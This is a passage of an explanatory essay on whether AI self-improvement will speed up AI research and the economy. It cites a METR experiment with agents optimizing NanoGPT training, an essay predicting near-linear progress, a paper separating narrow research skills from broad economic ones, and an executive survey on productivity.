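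Other evidence points to rapidly diminishing returns. In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors could keep going, at roughly $2,500 for each extra 1% of speed. The agents' curve came from a single run on one kind of problem. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts a similar pattern for the whole field, with more agents and computing power bringing more repetition and waste. It predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

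AI could also accelerate in only some areas. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that raise economic output. The research loop needs only the narrow skills, which are easier to train because a computer can check the results. A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might therefore barely change the growth of world output for some time.

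The feedback loop that Kremer described ran through the whole economy, which AI has barely begun to affect. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.
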